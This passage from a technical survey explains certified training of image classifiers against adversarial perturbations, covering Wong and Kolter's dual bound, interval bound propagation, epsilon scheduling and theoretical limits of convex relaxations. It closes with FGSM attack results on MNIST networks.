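In the example, the input of the first ReLU ranges from −0.8 to 1.2 and that of the second from −1.5 to 0.5, so both are unstable. The margin is lowest when the first output is as high as its triangle allows and the second is as low as its triangle allows. This happens at x = 0.5, where the first output can be 0.9 and the second 0, for a margin of c − 0.9. The real first ReLU outputs only 0.7 there, so the relaxation lowers the margin at that point by 0.2.

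Solving these programs during training would take far too long. Training for 100 epochs on 60,000 MNIST pictures, with nine rival classes for each picture, would require solving 54 million of them, each with a variable for every neuron.

### One backward pass instead of a solver

Every linear program has a second linear program called its dual. When the original problem is a minimization, any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints, even one that isn't optimal, gives a value at or below the original's minimum. Wong and Kolter's main technical result is that a single backward pass through a slightly altered copy of the network produces such a solution without a solver.

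The pass resembles backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients. It carries a list v that measures how strongly the relaxed margin depends on each neuron (v is their ν with the opposite sign):

```
start:            v = 1 for the true class, −1 for the rival, 0 for the rest
through a layer:  v ← Wᵀv
through a ReLU:   vⱼ ← 0                      if uⱼ ≤ 0
                  vⱼ ← vⱼ                     if lⱼ ≥ 0
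                  vⱼ ← vⱼ · uⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ)      if lⱼ < 0 < uⱼ
```

Ordinary backpropagation multiplies by 0 or 1 at each ReLU, depending on whether the unit is on for the picture in question. Here an unstable unit multiplies by a fraction instead. Once the pass reaches the pixels, where the list is v₀, the lower limit J on the margin is:

```
J = x·v₀ − ε·Σ|v₀| + Σ v·b + Σ lⱼ · max(0, −vⱼ)
```

The first two terms are the same as for a linear classifier, the value at the unaltered picture minus the most that changes of ε per pixel can reduce it. The third term adds up the constants b from all the layers. The fourth sums over only the unstable units and is never positive, because their lower limits l are negative.

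The formula in effect replaces every unstable ReLU with a straight line. If a higher output from the unit would lower the margin, the safe choice is the upper side of the triangle. If a higher output would raise the margin, the line must stay at or below the ReLU, as any line αẑ with a slope α between 0 and 1 does. The dual leaves α free for each unit, and Wong and Kolter set it to u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line. Each unstable unit then multiplies v by its own fixed fraction, whatever the sign of v. This makes the whole pass linear, and they use that linearity to process many neurons together. Wong (2020) notes in *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks* that other researchers later reached the same algorithm by carrying bounds forward through a network with linearised ReLUs.

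In the example, the first ReLU has weight −1 and slope 1.2/2 = 0.6, and the second has weight 2 and slope 0.5/2 = 0.25. The two entries of v are therefore −0.6 and 0.5, which add up to −0.1 at the input:

```
J = 0 − 1·0.1 + (c − 0.6·0.2 − 0.5·0.5) − 0.8·0.6 = c − 0.95
```

The fixed slope gives a bound 0.05 looser than the exact solution of the linear program. A slope of 0.3 for the second ReLU would have matched the exact solution, c − 0.9, while a slope of 0 would have given c − 1.2. Wong and Kolter also solved the linear program exactly on their trained MNIST network, and the fixed slopes gave nearly the same bound. The two bounds were much further apart on random and ordinarily trained networks.

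The table also includes the result of interval bound propagation (IBP), which treats each ReLU as able to take any value in its own range, independently of the others. Under IBP, the first ReLU can output 1.2 while the second outputs 0, although no single x produces both outputs.

| How the margin is computed | Margin | c = 0.6 | c = 0.8 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered input | c − 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
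| Average under uniform noise | c − 0.235 | 0.365 | 0.565 | 0.765 |
| After FGSM | c − 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| True worst case | c − 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Exact linear program | c − 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wong and Kolter's fixed dual | c − 0.95 | −0.35 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Intervals | c − 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

At c = 0.6 the classifier is wrong for every x between 0.4 and 0.6. FGSM misses this stretch, while 10% of random draws land in it. Random draws hit it that often only because there is just one input variable. With 784 pixels, the region that causes errors is usually a far smaller share of the ball.

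At c = 0.8 the classifier is robust, but even the exact solution of the linear program cannot prove it. At c = 1 the dual bound proves robustness with a margin of 0.05, but the interval bounds are too loose to prove it.

### Finding the limits l and u

Each ReLU's triangle depends on its l and u, so these must be known for every ReLU before the backward pass can start. In the first layer, each unit's input is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the calculation for a linear classifier gives l and u exactly.

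For the second layer, Wong and Kolter treat each unit as the network's output. The bound J for that unit gives l, and the same bound for the unit with its sign reversed gives u. This calculation uses only the limits of the first layer. The third layer then uses the limits of the first two, and so on up to the scores. Any looseness in the limits of an early layer widens the triangles in later ones, so errors can build up with depth.

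Plain intervals would give these limits faster, and in the first layer they give the same answer. Wong and Kolter tried them on a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers and two outputs, at ε = 0.05. The first output actually ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, and their convex set followed this range closely, while the intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47. At ε = 0.25 the convex set also became much looser, because a larger ε makes more units unstable and their triangles bigger.

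Training on the bound reduces the number of unstable units, which tightens the bound and reduces computation. In the trained MNIST network, only a small share of the units were unstable for a typical picture, and about 90% of the units in the third layer were off for every allowed version of it. This is partly because the term ε·Σ|v₀| acts as a penalty on the weights. The penalty left the network with sparse filters, some of them entirely zero, and a network with many zero filters has less capacity to tell pictures apart.

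### Turning the bound into a loss

With a lower limit J₁, J₂ and so on for each rival class, the training loss is the usual cross-entropy with the limits in place of the margins:

```
bound on the loss = log(1 + e^(−J₁) + e^(−J₂) + …)
```

No margin in the ball falls below its limit, so the worst-case loss cannot exceed this number. The proof covers any loss that rises as the margins fall and stays the same when one adds a constant to all the scores. The formula introduces some further slack because it combines the lowest margins against different rivals as if one change to the picture achieved them all, when each may need a different change.

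In the example with c = 1, the loss is 0.37 on the unaltered input and 0.55 in the true worst case, and the dual bound is 0.67. The bound is just below log 2, which is low enough to prove the answer correct.

The training loop has the same shape as for PGD training:

```
for each batch of pictures x with classes y:
    compute l and u layer by layer
    run the backward pass for every rival class to get J₁, J₂, …
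    θ ← θ − η · ∇θ log(1 + e^(−J₁) + e^(−J₂) + …)
```

Everything in this loop, including l and u, is an explicit function of the weights, so standard software can differentiate it. The trainer does not have to search for an inner maximum or rely on Danskin's theorem. It minimises a substitute for the worst-case loss, but the gradient of that substitute is exact.

The method also works for other perturbation sets. Under an ℓ2 limit, for instance, the Euclidean length of v₀ replaces Σ|v₀|, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

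### What the certificate guarantees

A training picture has a certificate if every J for it is positive. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with 12 random points on a plane, each surrounded by a square reaching 0.08 in every direction. Ordinary training classified the points correctly but left class boundaries running through some of the squares. Certified training classified every point in every square correctly, and the bound proved this. On real datasets the training usually leaves some pictures without a certificate, because it only lowers the average of the bound.

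Training gives no advance guarantee for new pictures, but one can run the same calculation on a test picture. If the true class is known, the result counts towards certified accuracy. One can also find the picture's provable distance, the largest ε for which the certificate holds, in five or six steps of Newton's method. For correctly classified MNIST pictures, this distance was around 0.007 after ordinary training and 0.1 after certified training.

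The true class is unknown once a classifier is deployed, so Wong and Kolter compare the predicted class with all the others. If every J is positive, this certifies that no picture within ε of the input gets a different prediction. The input then cannot be an adversarial version of a picture that the network classifies correctly, because that picture would lie within ε of the input and get a different prediction. Flagging every input without a certificate therefore catches every adversarial example within ε of the original picture.

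Checking pictures against the bound also raises false alarms. The MNIST network correctly classifies roughly 4% of the unaltered test pictures without the bound being able to certify them. With an ordinarily trained network of the same design, the check would flag practically every picture, because the bound certified none of that network's correct answers at ε = 0.1.

An attacker can cause more false alarms on purpose. A slightly altered version of a certified picture keeps its correct prediction but may fail certification, because the ball around it extends up to 2ε from the original, beyond the region the original certificate covers. A certificate also does not show that the prediction is right, since a network can misread an unaltered picture and give the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

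### The cost, and how the 2018 follow-up reduced it

The MNIST network took about 5 hours to train for 100 epochs on one Titan X graphics card, which Wong and Kolter estimate is 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Most of that time goes into computing the limits l and u. The sum Σ|v₀| requires every entry of v₀ for every unit whose limits are needed, so the computer has to send one vector through the network for each input value and another for each unstable unit. Before counting any unstable units, an MNIST picture needs 784 vectors and an ImageNet picture about 150,000. In the worst case, the work grows with the square of the number of units.

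Later in 2018 the two of them, with Frank Schmidt and Jan Hendrik Metzen of the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, found a way to make the work grow only in proportion to the number of units. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, estimate the sum of absolute values with random numbers from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If one multiplies each entry of v₀ by an independent standard Cauchy number and adds up the products, the total has the same distribution as a single standard Cauchy number multiplied by Σ|v₀|. Half of all standard Cauchy numbers lie between −1 and 1. The median size of many such totals is therefore close to Σ|v₀|:

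```
Σ|v₀|  ≈  median of |v₀·R₁|, |v₀·R₂|, …, |v₀·Rᵣ|
```

Each R is a list of random numbers that the computer sends through the network once, so r passes replace the hundreds or thousands needed before. The computer estimates the other computationally demanding sum in J, over the unstable units, the same way, because max(0, v) equals (|v| + v)/2. Most experiments used 50 projections. On MNIST, 10 were enough to match the test results of training with the exact bound, and with 10 an epoch on the original network took less than a minute and used under 700 megabytes of memory.

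The estimate can come out too low, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. Wong and colleagues accept this during training and compute the exact bound on the test images, where the calculation needs less memory because the computer does not have to store gradients. For networks too large for the exact calculation, they also worked out a certificate that holds with a chosen probability. For the small MNIST network, 99% confidence requires 6,572 estimates to hold at once. For each one, they take the largest of ten estimates, each made with 200 projections.

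In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact bound ran out of memory at a little over 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate handled 4.2 million in about a second. Whole networks were still slow to train. The largest one for CIFAR-10, with about 107,000 hidden units, took 28 minutes per epoch, or more than a day for all 60 epochs.

The second extension covers more kinds of network. The 2018 derivation assumed that each layer feeds only the next, but residual networks (ResNets) have skip connections, which add the output of one layer to that of a later one. Wong and colleagues derive a separate backward rule for each type of component, so software can assemble the bound for a new design automatically. A skip connection carries v backwards along the same shortcut. Some standard components fit the method badly, such as batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's inputs to keep them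 in a convenient range. It tended to speed up training but loosened the bound, because it centres those inputs around zero, where ReLUs are unstable.

Their third addition is a cascade of networks, meant to address the lost capacity. They train one network, remove the training pictures it certifies, train a second network on the rest, and repeat. A new picture gets its label from the first network in the sequence that can certify its own prediction. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the cascade cut the share of test pictures without a certificate from 46.1% to 36.4%, but raised the error on unperturbed pictures from 31.7% to 35.9%.

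Each network's certificate is valid for that network, but it does not strictly carry over to the cascade. Suppose the first network predicts "dog" for a picture of a cat without certifying it, and the second network certifies "cat", so the cascade answers "cat". An attacker may be able to move the picture further into the first network's "dog" region, to a point where that network does certify "dog". The cascade then answers "dog", although the change was within ε. To rule this out, the procedure would have to prove that no earlier network certifies a different class anywhere in the ball, and it does not check this. The error rates for cascades are therefore not proven limits, unlike those for single networks.

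### Interval bound propagation

Wong and Kolter considered plain intervals too loose to be of use for robust classification. Later in 2018, a DeepMind team showed that they can work well if one trains the network on them from the start. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the range of each neuron by its midpoint μ and half-width r:

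```
at the pixels:           μ = x              r = ε
through a layer:         μ ← Wμ + b         r ← |W|r
limits before the ReLU:  l = μ − r          u = μ + r
after the ReLU:          l ← max(0, l)      u ← max(0, u)
```

Here |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The new limits give the midpoint and half-width for the next layer. In the small example, the input ranges of the ReLUs are 0.2 ± 1 and −0.5 ± 1, so their outputs range from 0 to 1.2 and from 0 to 0.5. The lowest margin these ranges permit is c − 1.2 + 2·0, the value in the last row of the table.

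Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound by merging the network's last layer with the subtraction of the rival's score from the true class's score before applying the intervals. Suppose a hidden unit z ranges from 0 to 1, the true class scores 3z and the rival scores 2z. Separate intervals for the two scores allow 0 for the true class and 2 for the rival, a margin of −2. Subtracting the scores first gives a margin of z, which is never negative. The gain was small but consistent, and larger for small networks.

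Their loss is a mixture of the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture and the loss computed from the interval limits:

```
κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (interval bound on the loss)
```

They begin with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lower it, usually to 0.5. This helps preserve standard accuracy.

The intervals need only about two extra forward passes per picture, whatever the size of the network. Gowal and colleagues timed four kinds of training with the same small MNIST network and graphics card:

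| Training | Time per epoch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 seconds |
| IBP | 3.5 seconds |
| PGD with seven steps | 8.5 seconds |
| Wong and colleagues, with 50 projections | 2 minutes |

IBP was faster than both adversarial training and the older certified method. They could use it to train a network with 230,000 hidden units, whereas they could not scale the random-projection method beyond their medium-sized network of 47,000.

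Intervals prove very little about a network that was not trained with them. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* applied them to an MNIST network trained with PGD. At ε = 0.1 the intervals certified none of the test images, even though PGD could fool the network on fewer than 3% of them. The intervals gave useful results only for ε below 0.001.

### Why ε has to rise gradually

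Most certified training starts with an ε near zero and raises it over many epochs, because the ranges of possible values widen from layer to layer. If each unit in a layer has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and every input has half-width r, the formula for r gives every output a half-width of 10r. A ReLU halves a range centred on zero, so the ranges grow about fivefold per layer and more than 600-fold over four layers. Gowal and colleagues give this growth, which is worse in larger networks, as the main reason for scheduling ε carefully.

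When the ranges are this wide at the start, the bound is enormous and contains almost no information about the digits. The easiest way to reduce it is probably to shrink the weights until the picture hardly affects the scores. In the experiments in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a network that started at the full ε of 0.1 collapsed to equal probabilities for all ten digits and never recovered. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, Gowal and colleagues could not train any network without a schedule, and the best accuracy was 11.35%, the same as answering "1" for every test picture.

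At ε = 0 the bound equals the ordinary loss, so the network can first learn to tell the classes apart. Raising ε in small steps then widens the ranges gradually, so the weights have time to adapt. In the tutorial's interval-trained network, for example, the training loss jumped from 0.13 to 1.72 when ε rose from 0.01 to 0.05, then fell to 0.35 over the next four epochs. The final increase to 0.1 raised the loss only to 0.49.

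Wong and Kolter's tighter bound is less sensitive but has the same problem. Their MNIST training at ε = 0.1 got stuck with some random initial weights. All of those runs succeeded when ε started at 0.05 and rose in equal steps over the first 50 of 100 epochs. On harder data, IBP needs ε to rise over a longer period. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues spent half of their 100,000 training steps raising ε to its final value.

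## What mathematical results predict about each method

### A linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, one can work out exactly what each kind of training does. The margin is a weighted sum of the pixels. Write ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ for the square root of the sum of their squares. The worst ℓ∞ change then compares as follows with noise that moves each pixel by +ε or −ε at random:

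```
worst change:      margin falls by ε·‖w‖₁
random ±ε noise:   margin changes by 0 on average, with standard deviation ε·‖w‖₂
```

For a linear classifier with 784 weights of size 0.1, the worst perturbation of at most ε = 0.1 per pixel changes the output by 7.84. Independent random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 per pixel changes it by an amount with standard deviation 0.28, which is smaller by a factor of √784 = 28. This ratio is lower when the weights differ in size, and falls to 1 for a classifier that uses a single pixel.

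Suppose an image has a margin of 1. The worst perturbation lowers it to −6.84, but only about one random noise draw in 6,000 causes a mistake. The loss is 0.31 without noise, 0.32 on average with noise, and 6.84 in the worst case. Training with noise therefore rarely includes the harmful direction. It still has a small effect, because a fall in the margin raises the loss slightly more than an equal rise lowers it. To a first approximation, the effect is a mild penalty on ‖w‖₂², whereas ℓ∞ robustness depends on ‖w‖₁.

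Goodfellow and colleagues measured the effect of worst-case perturbations on a trained linear classifier, a logistic regression that separated MNIST 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

For a linear classifier with two classes, adversarial and certified training minimise the same loss. FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation. Wong and Kolter's bound has no ReLUs to relax, so it reduces to the margin minus ε‖w‖₁, as do interval bounds. Any difference between adversarial and certified training on a two-class problem must therefore come from the network's nonlinearity.

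With more than two classes, there is a small difference between the bound and the true worst-case loss even without ReLUs, because the bound treats each rival class separately. Suppose the true class scores 1, one rival scores x and another scores −x, where an attacker can set x anywhere from −1 to 1. The attacker can raise either rival's score to 1 but not both at once, so the worst-case loss is log(1 + 1 + e⁻²), or 0.76. The bound is calculated with a margin of zero against both rivals, which gives log 3, or 1.10.

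Goodfellow and colleagues found that an overly pessimistic penalty can stop a network from learning. As an alternative to adversarial training, they penalised ‖w‖₁ in the first layer of an MNIST network. Even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε they used for attacks, left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training images.

The linear calculation applies to an image network only to the extent that the network is nearly linear across the whole perturbation ball. Training can destroy this near-linearity, as happened in the networks that collapsed under FGSM training.

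### Random directions and curved boundaries

Fawzi and colleagues extended the comparison to classifiers with curved class boundaries, measuring changes by Euclidean length. Let r be the length of the smallest change that fools the classifier on a given picture, and d the number of inputs. A change in a random direction must be about √d times as long as r to cross a boundary, or nearly 400 times as long for an ImageNet picture. They also found that an attacker who can choose the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions needs a change of length r·√(d/m), which is 10 times r for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions.

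The theorem requires smooth, nearly flat boundaries, with curvature times r below a small constant times m/d. This condition is strictest for purely random noise, where m = 1. On four ordinarily trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured length averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. These averages include only subspaces with at least a hundredth of the dimensions, so they exclude single random directions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi et al., 2018) derives the same √d scaling for uniform and Gaussian noise on linear classifiers with random weights.

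Training with Gaussian noise may push the decision boundary only a short distance from an image. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of about 5.5. If the boundary is flat, however, only the component of the noise perpendicular to it matters, and that component has a standard deviation of 0.1. The boundary therefore needs to be only 0.23 away for the classifier to err on 1% of the noisy copies. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 8/255 can move the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74.

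Fawzi and colleagues examined two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, not their full curvature. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature, as they define it, is infinite. Their theorem relates two distances for a given classifier but does not predict how training on noise will change either one. Researchers have since measured how closely errors on noisy images correspond to nearby adversarial examples.

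### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

PGD training lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight percentage points in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem in which robustness unavoidably reduces standard accuracy, even with unlimited training data.

Each input in the problem has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean η for one class and −η for the other. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them identifies the class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 2η. Such an attack makes the weak features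 look as if they came from the other class but hardly changes the strong feature.

After this attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy must get at least four fifths of them right, so it misclassifies the matching attacked inputs. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. At 96% standard accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both measures.

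Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, in this problem, a linear classifier trained to minimise the ordinary loss (a standard support vector machine loss) has over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the worst-case loss gives 95% on both. Certified training would also give 95% on both, because the classifier is linear. Noise training would give almost the same result as minimising the ordinary loss, because random changes of ±0.06 raise the variance of each weak feature only from 1 to 1.0036.

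The classes in this problem overlap, because Gaussian numbers have no upper or lower limit. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that classes of real images do not. They computed the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest training image of a different class:

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
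|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, they first removed a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In every row, half the distance exceeds the usual ε, so the balls around images of different classes do not overlap. (At ε = 0.4, which some MNIST papers use, the balls around the closest pair do overlap, and no classifier can be right throughout both.)

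Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect standard and robust accuracy for changes up to r. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. This works because a change of at most r leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other class. The classifier's scores also change slowly as the image changes, and the researchers make this property a goal for training.

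This classifier needs every possible image in each class, which nobody has. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is their largest difference at any single pixel value, so separation in this sense is a weak requirement. A new cat photograph may be far from every dog in the training set and still be closer to one of those dogs than to any training cat. The result therefore removes one argument that the trade-off is inevitable, but gives no reason to expect a trained network to avoid it.

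Tsipras and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, networks may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose some of it when robust training removes those features. The disagreement is therefore about whether robust training can make networks accurate without them. Yang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood ten-step PGD on 93% of training images but only 44% of test images.

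### How much data robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical reason for such a gap. In the paper's first model, a picture is its class pattern, θ or −θ, plus Gaussian noise on every pixel. The entries of θ are typically about 1 in size. The noise has standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4), where d is the number of pixels, which is large enough to hide the pattern at any single pixel.

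One labelled picture is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% standard error. The learner simply uses the picture, with its sign reversed for the second class, as the weights w. On a new picture the margin is about d, because the contributions of the pattern add up over all the pixels while the noise mostly cancels. But the weights themselves are mostly noise, so ‖w‖₁ is roughly dσ, and an attacker who can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁ easily wins. Averaging n labelled pictures divides the noise in the weights by √n:

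```
margin without attack:     about d
attacker can remove:       about ε·d·σ/√n,  proportional to ε·d^(5/4)/√n
robust once n exceeds:     a constant times ε²·√d
```

Schmidt and colleagues prove that any learning algorithm given fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d pictures has an expected robust error close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. This limit applies equally to noise training, adversarial training and certified training. The factor √d is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 for ImageNet, but the constants are unknown, so these factors can't be converted into numbers of pictures.

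Their second model has only black and white pixels, each of which matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs many more pictures to become robust. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white needs only one, because rounding undoes any change too small to move a pixel past the midpoint. Mądry and colleagues found filters that do similar thresholding in their robust MNIST network. Schmidt and colleagues added a thresholding layer to MNIST networks by hand and found that the networks then needed far less data to become robust.

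The two models need similar amounts of data for standard accuracy but very different amounts for robustness. Photographs follow neither model, so the first theorem cannot give a data requirement for them. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also reports that the extra data needed depends on the distribution. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes the difficulty to generalisation and emphasises the amount of training data. Rice, Wong and Kolter's gain on CIFAR-10 from half a million extra pictures is consistent with this.

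### Exact verification is hard in the worst case

The remaining results concern the bounds that certified training relies on. Guy Katz and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), proved that deciding whether an allowed input can drive a ReLU network to a forbidden output is NP-complete. Checking such an input takes one pass through the network, but finding one may be hard. Robustness checking asks the opposite question, whether no such input exists, so Wurm classifies it as co-NP-complete. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* notes that even approximating robust accuracy is hard in general.

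Katz and colleagues also built a solver and used it on networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. These networks were an order of magnitude larger than those earlier exact tools could handle. Many current verifiers use branch and bound, which *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) tries to speed up. The verifier first tries to prove robustness with a relaxation like Wong and Kolter's. If that fails, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, so that neuron no longer needs a relaxation. The verifier repeats this until it has settled every case, so the choice of neuron largely determines how long it takes.

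Certified training leaves fewer unstable neurons to split, so its networks should be easier to verify exactly than adversarially trained ones. The NP-completeness result, like Soltanalian's theorem, does not establish how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

### What intervals can and cannot prove

Intervals are the loosest of the bounds, but in principle they can prove a surprising amount. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, showed that for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance t, some ReLU network approximates the function to within t. For every box of inputs, this network's interval limits are within t of the function's lowest and highest values on that box. The same holds for tighter relaxations.

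This is possible because the intervals depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. One of their examples is a function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two ways to write it are:

```
1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)     intervals for x from 0 to 2:   −1 to 2
ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))             intervals for x from 0 to 2:    0 to 1
```

The second network gives the exact range. In the first, the intervals treat the two ReLUs as independent.

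For any accurate and robust network, there is therefore another that behaves almost identically and whose robustness can be proved using interval bounds. But the theorem does not limit the size of the second network. The construction adds up bump-shaped functions placed on a grid over the input space, and the number of grid boxes grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* that no efficient general procedure can construct such networks.

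Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. They consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in a different class from the outer two. A small network can classify every input correctly up to the halfway points at −1 and 1. But no ReLU network, however large, can be proven robust with intervals for every ε below 1.

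Let f be the network's output, positive for the middle class and negative for the outer one. If f is right for every ε below 1, it must equal zero at both −1 and 1. The researchers prove that whenever a network takes the same value at two points, the intervals computed for some smaller box strictly between those points also include that value. Here, the intervals cannot rule out an output of zero for some range of inputs inside −1 to 1, so the certificate fails at the corresponding ε.

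The two theorems are compatible because one guarantees a suitable network for each ε below 1, while the other rules out a single network that works for all of them. For example, the function 1 − |x| classifies the three points correctly and stays at least 0.1 away from zero within a distance of 0.9 of each point. A network with a tolerance of 0.05 can therefore be proven robust for ε = 0.9. For ε = 0.99, the tolerance must be below 0.01, which requires a different and probably larger network.

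The theorem Mirman and colleagues use to explain the low certified accuracy of trained networks can account for only part of it, because the theorem applies in the limit as the balls touch. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 is less than a third of the distance at which the closest pair of balls would touch. At this ε, the theorem of Baader, Mirman and Vechev guarantees that a suitable network exists, so low certified accuracy must come from limited network size, limited data or training that fails to find the right weights.

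Mirman and colleagues also proved a theorem for smaller balls, but only for networks with one hidden layer. If nine or more points are spaced 2 apart with alternating classes, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust at ε = 0.5. Image classifiers have more layers, and Wang and colleagues showed that two hidden layers are enough for interval approximation.

### Tighter relaxations

Wong and Kolter's triangle is the tightest convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that for every convex piecewise linear function of one input, some ReLU network computes the function in a way that lets the triangle give exact bounds on every box of inputs. This is not true of interval bounds. With two inputs, no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) in a way that lets the triangle give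 exact bounds on every box.

The obvious network for computing the maximum of x and y is y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y range from 0 to 1, its largest possible output is 1. Interval bounds treat the ReLU and y separately, so each can reach 1 and the upper bound is 2. The triangle relaxation limits the ReLU to at most (x − y + 1)/2, which lowers the bound to 1.5. A relaxation that handles the ReLU and y jointly can add the constraint that ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y, which gives a bound of exactly 1.

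Relaxations of this last kind are called multi-neuron relaxations. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that they too fail to give exact bounds on some networks, and that the error can be arbitrarily large. In one of their examples, the first part of a network can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never their midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two pairs also contains (1, 1). The second part computes |u − 1| + |v − 1| from the pair (u, v). This is at least 1 for every pair that can occur but 0 at (1, 1), so the relaxation reports a minimum of at most 0 instead of 1. Considering several layers together does not remove the problem in general unless the relaxation covers the whole network at once. A later revision includes proofs of all the paper's theorems in the proof checker Lean.

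Mao and colleagues also found that multi-neuron relaxations have an advantage over the triangle. Every continuous function made of flat pieces has some network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. Their general construction has no practical use because its final step clips the output to its exact range, and finding that range is the original problem. Multi-neuron relaxations can also help branch and bound, which never needs more cases with them than with the triangle and in one example needs exponentially fewer than with a common single-neuron relaxation.

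*(DNN)^2* (2026) uses semidefinite programs to seek tighter bounds. These programs can capture products of neuron values, but they take more computation than linear programs. The paper builds on an earlier result that a particular kind of convex program expresses ReLU verification with no relaxation error, though that exact program is as hard to solve as the original problem.

These theorems concern which networks have good bounds. Training also has to find those networks by gradient descent, so the theorems do not imply that a tighter relaxation will train a better classifier. Baader, Müller and colleagues point out that the best certified training methods of 2023 were all based on intervals, and they cite evidence that tighter relaxations give losses that are harder to minimise. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations but leave a practical algorithm to future work.

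## Robustness measured by attacking the trained networks

### Random noise compared with attacks

The linear calculations predict that noise training will do little against an attacker, because random noise almost never points in a harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues had already checked this on MNIST. They trained maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, and attacked them with FGSM:

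| Training (MNIST, ε = 0.25) | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| On noise of +ε or −ε per pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| On uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| On original and FGSM images | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Noise of ±0.25 changes every pixel by as much as FGSM does, so the altered images differ only in the signs of the changes. Training with random signs lowered the error rate by 3 points, while training with signs taken from the gradient lowered it by 71.

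The noise-trained networks were clearly not robust. The FGSM-trained network's error rate of 17.9% is less certain. It was measured on images made with the network's own gradient, and FGSM images made with an ordinary network's gradient fooled it slightly more often, 19.6% of the time. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who uses another network's gradient, so the network's own gradient was probably a poor guide to its errors.

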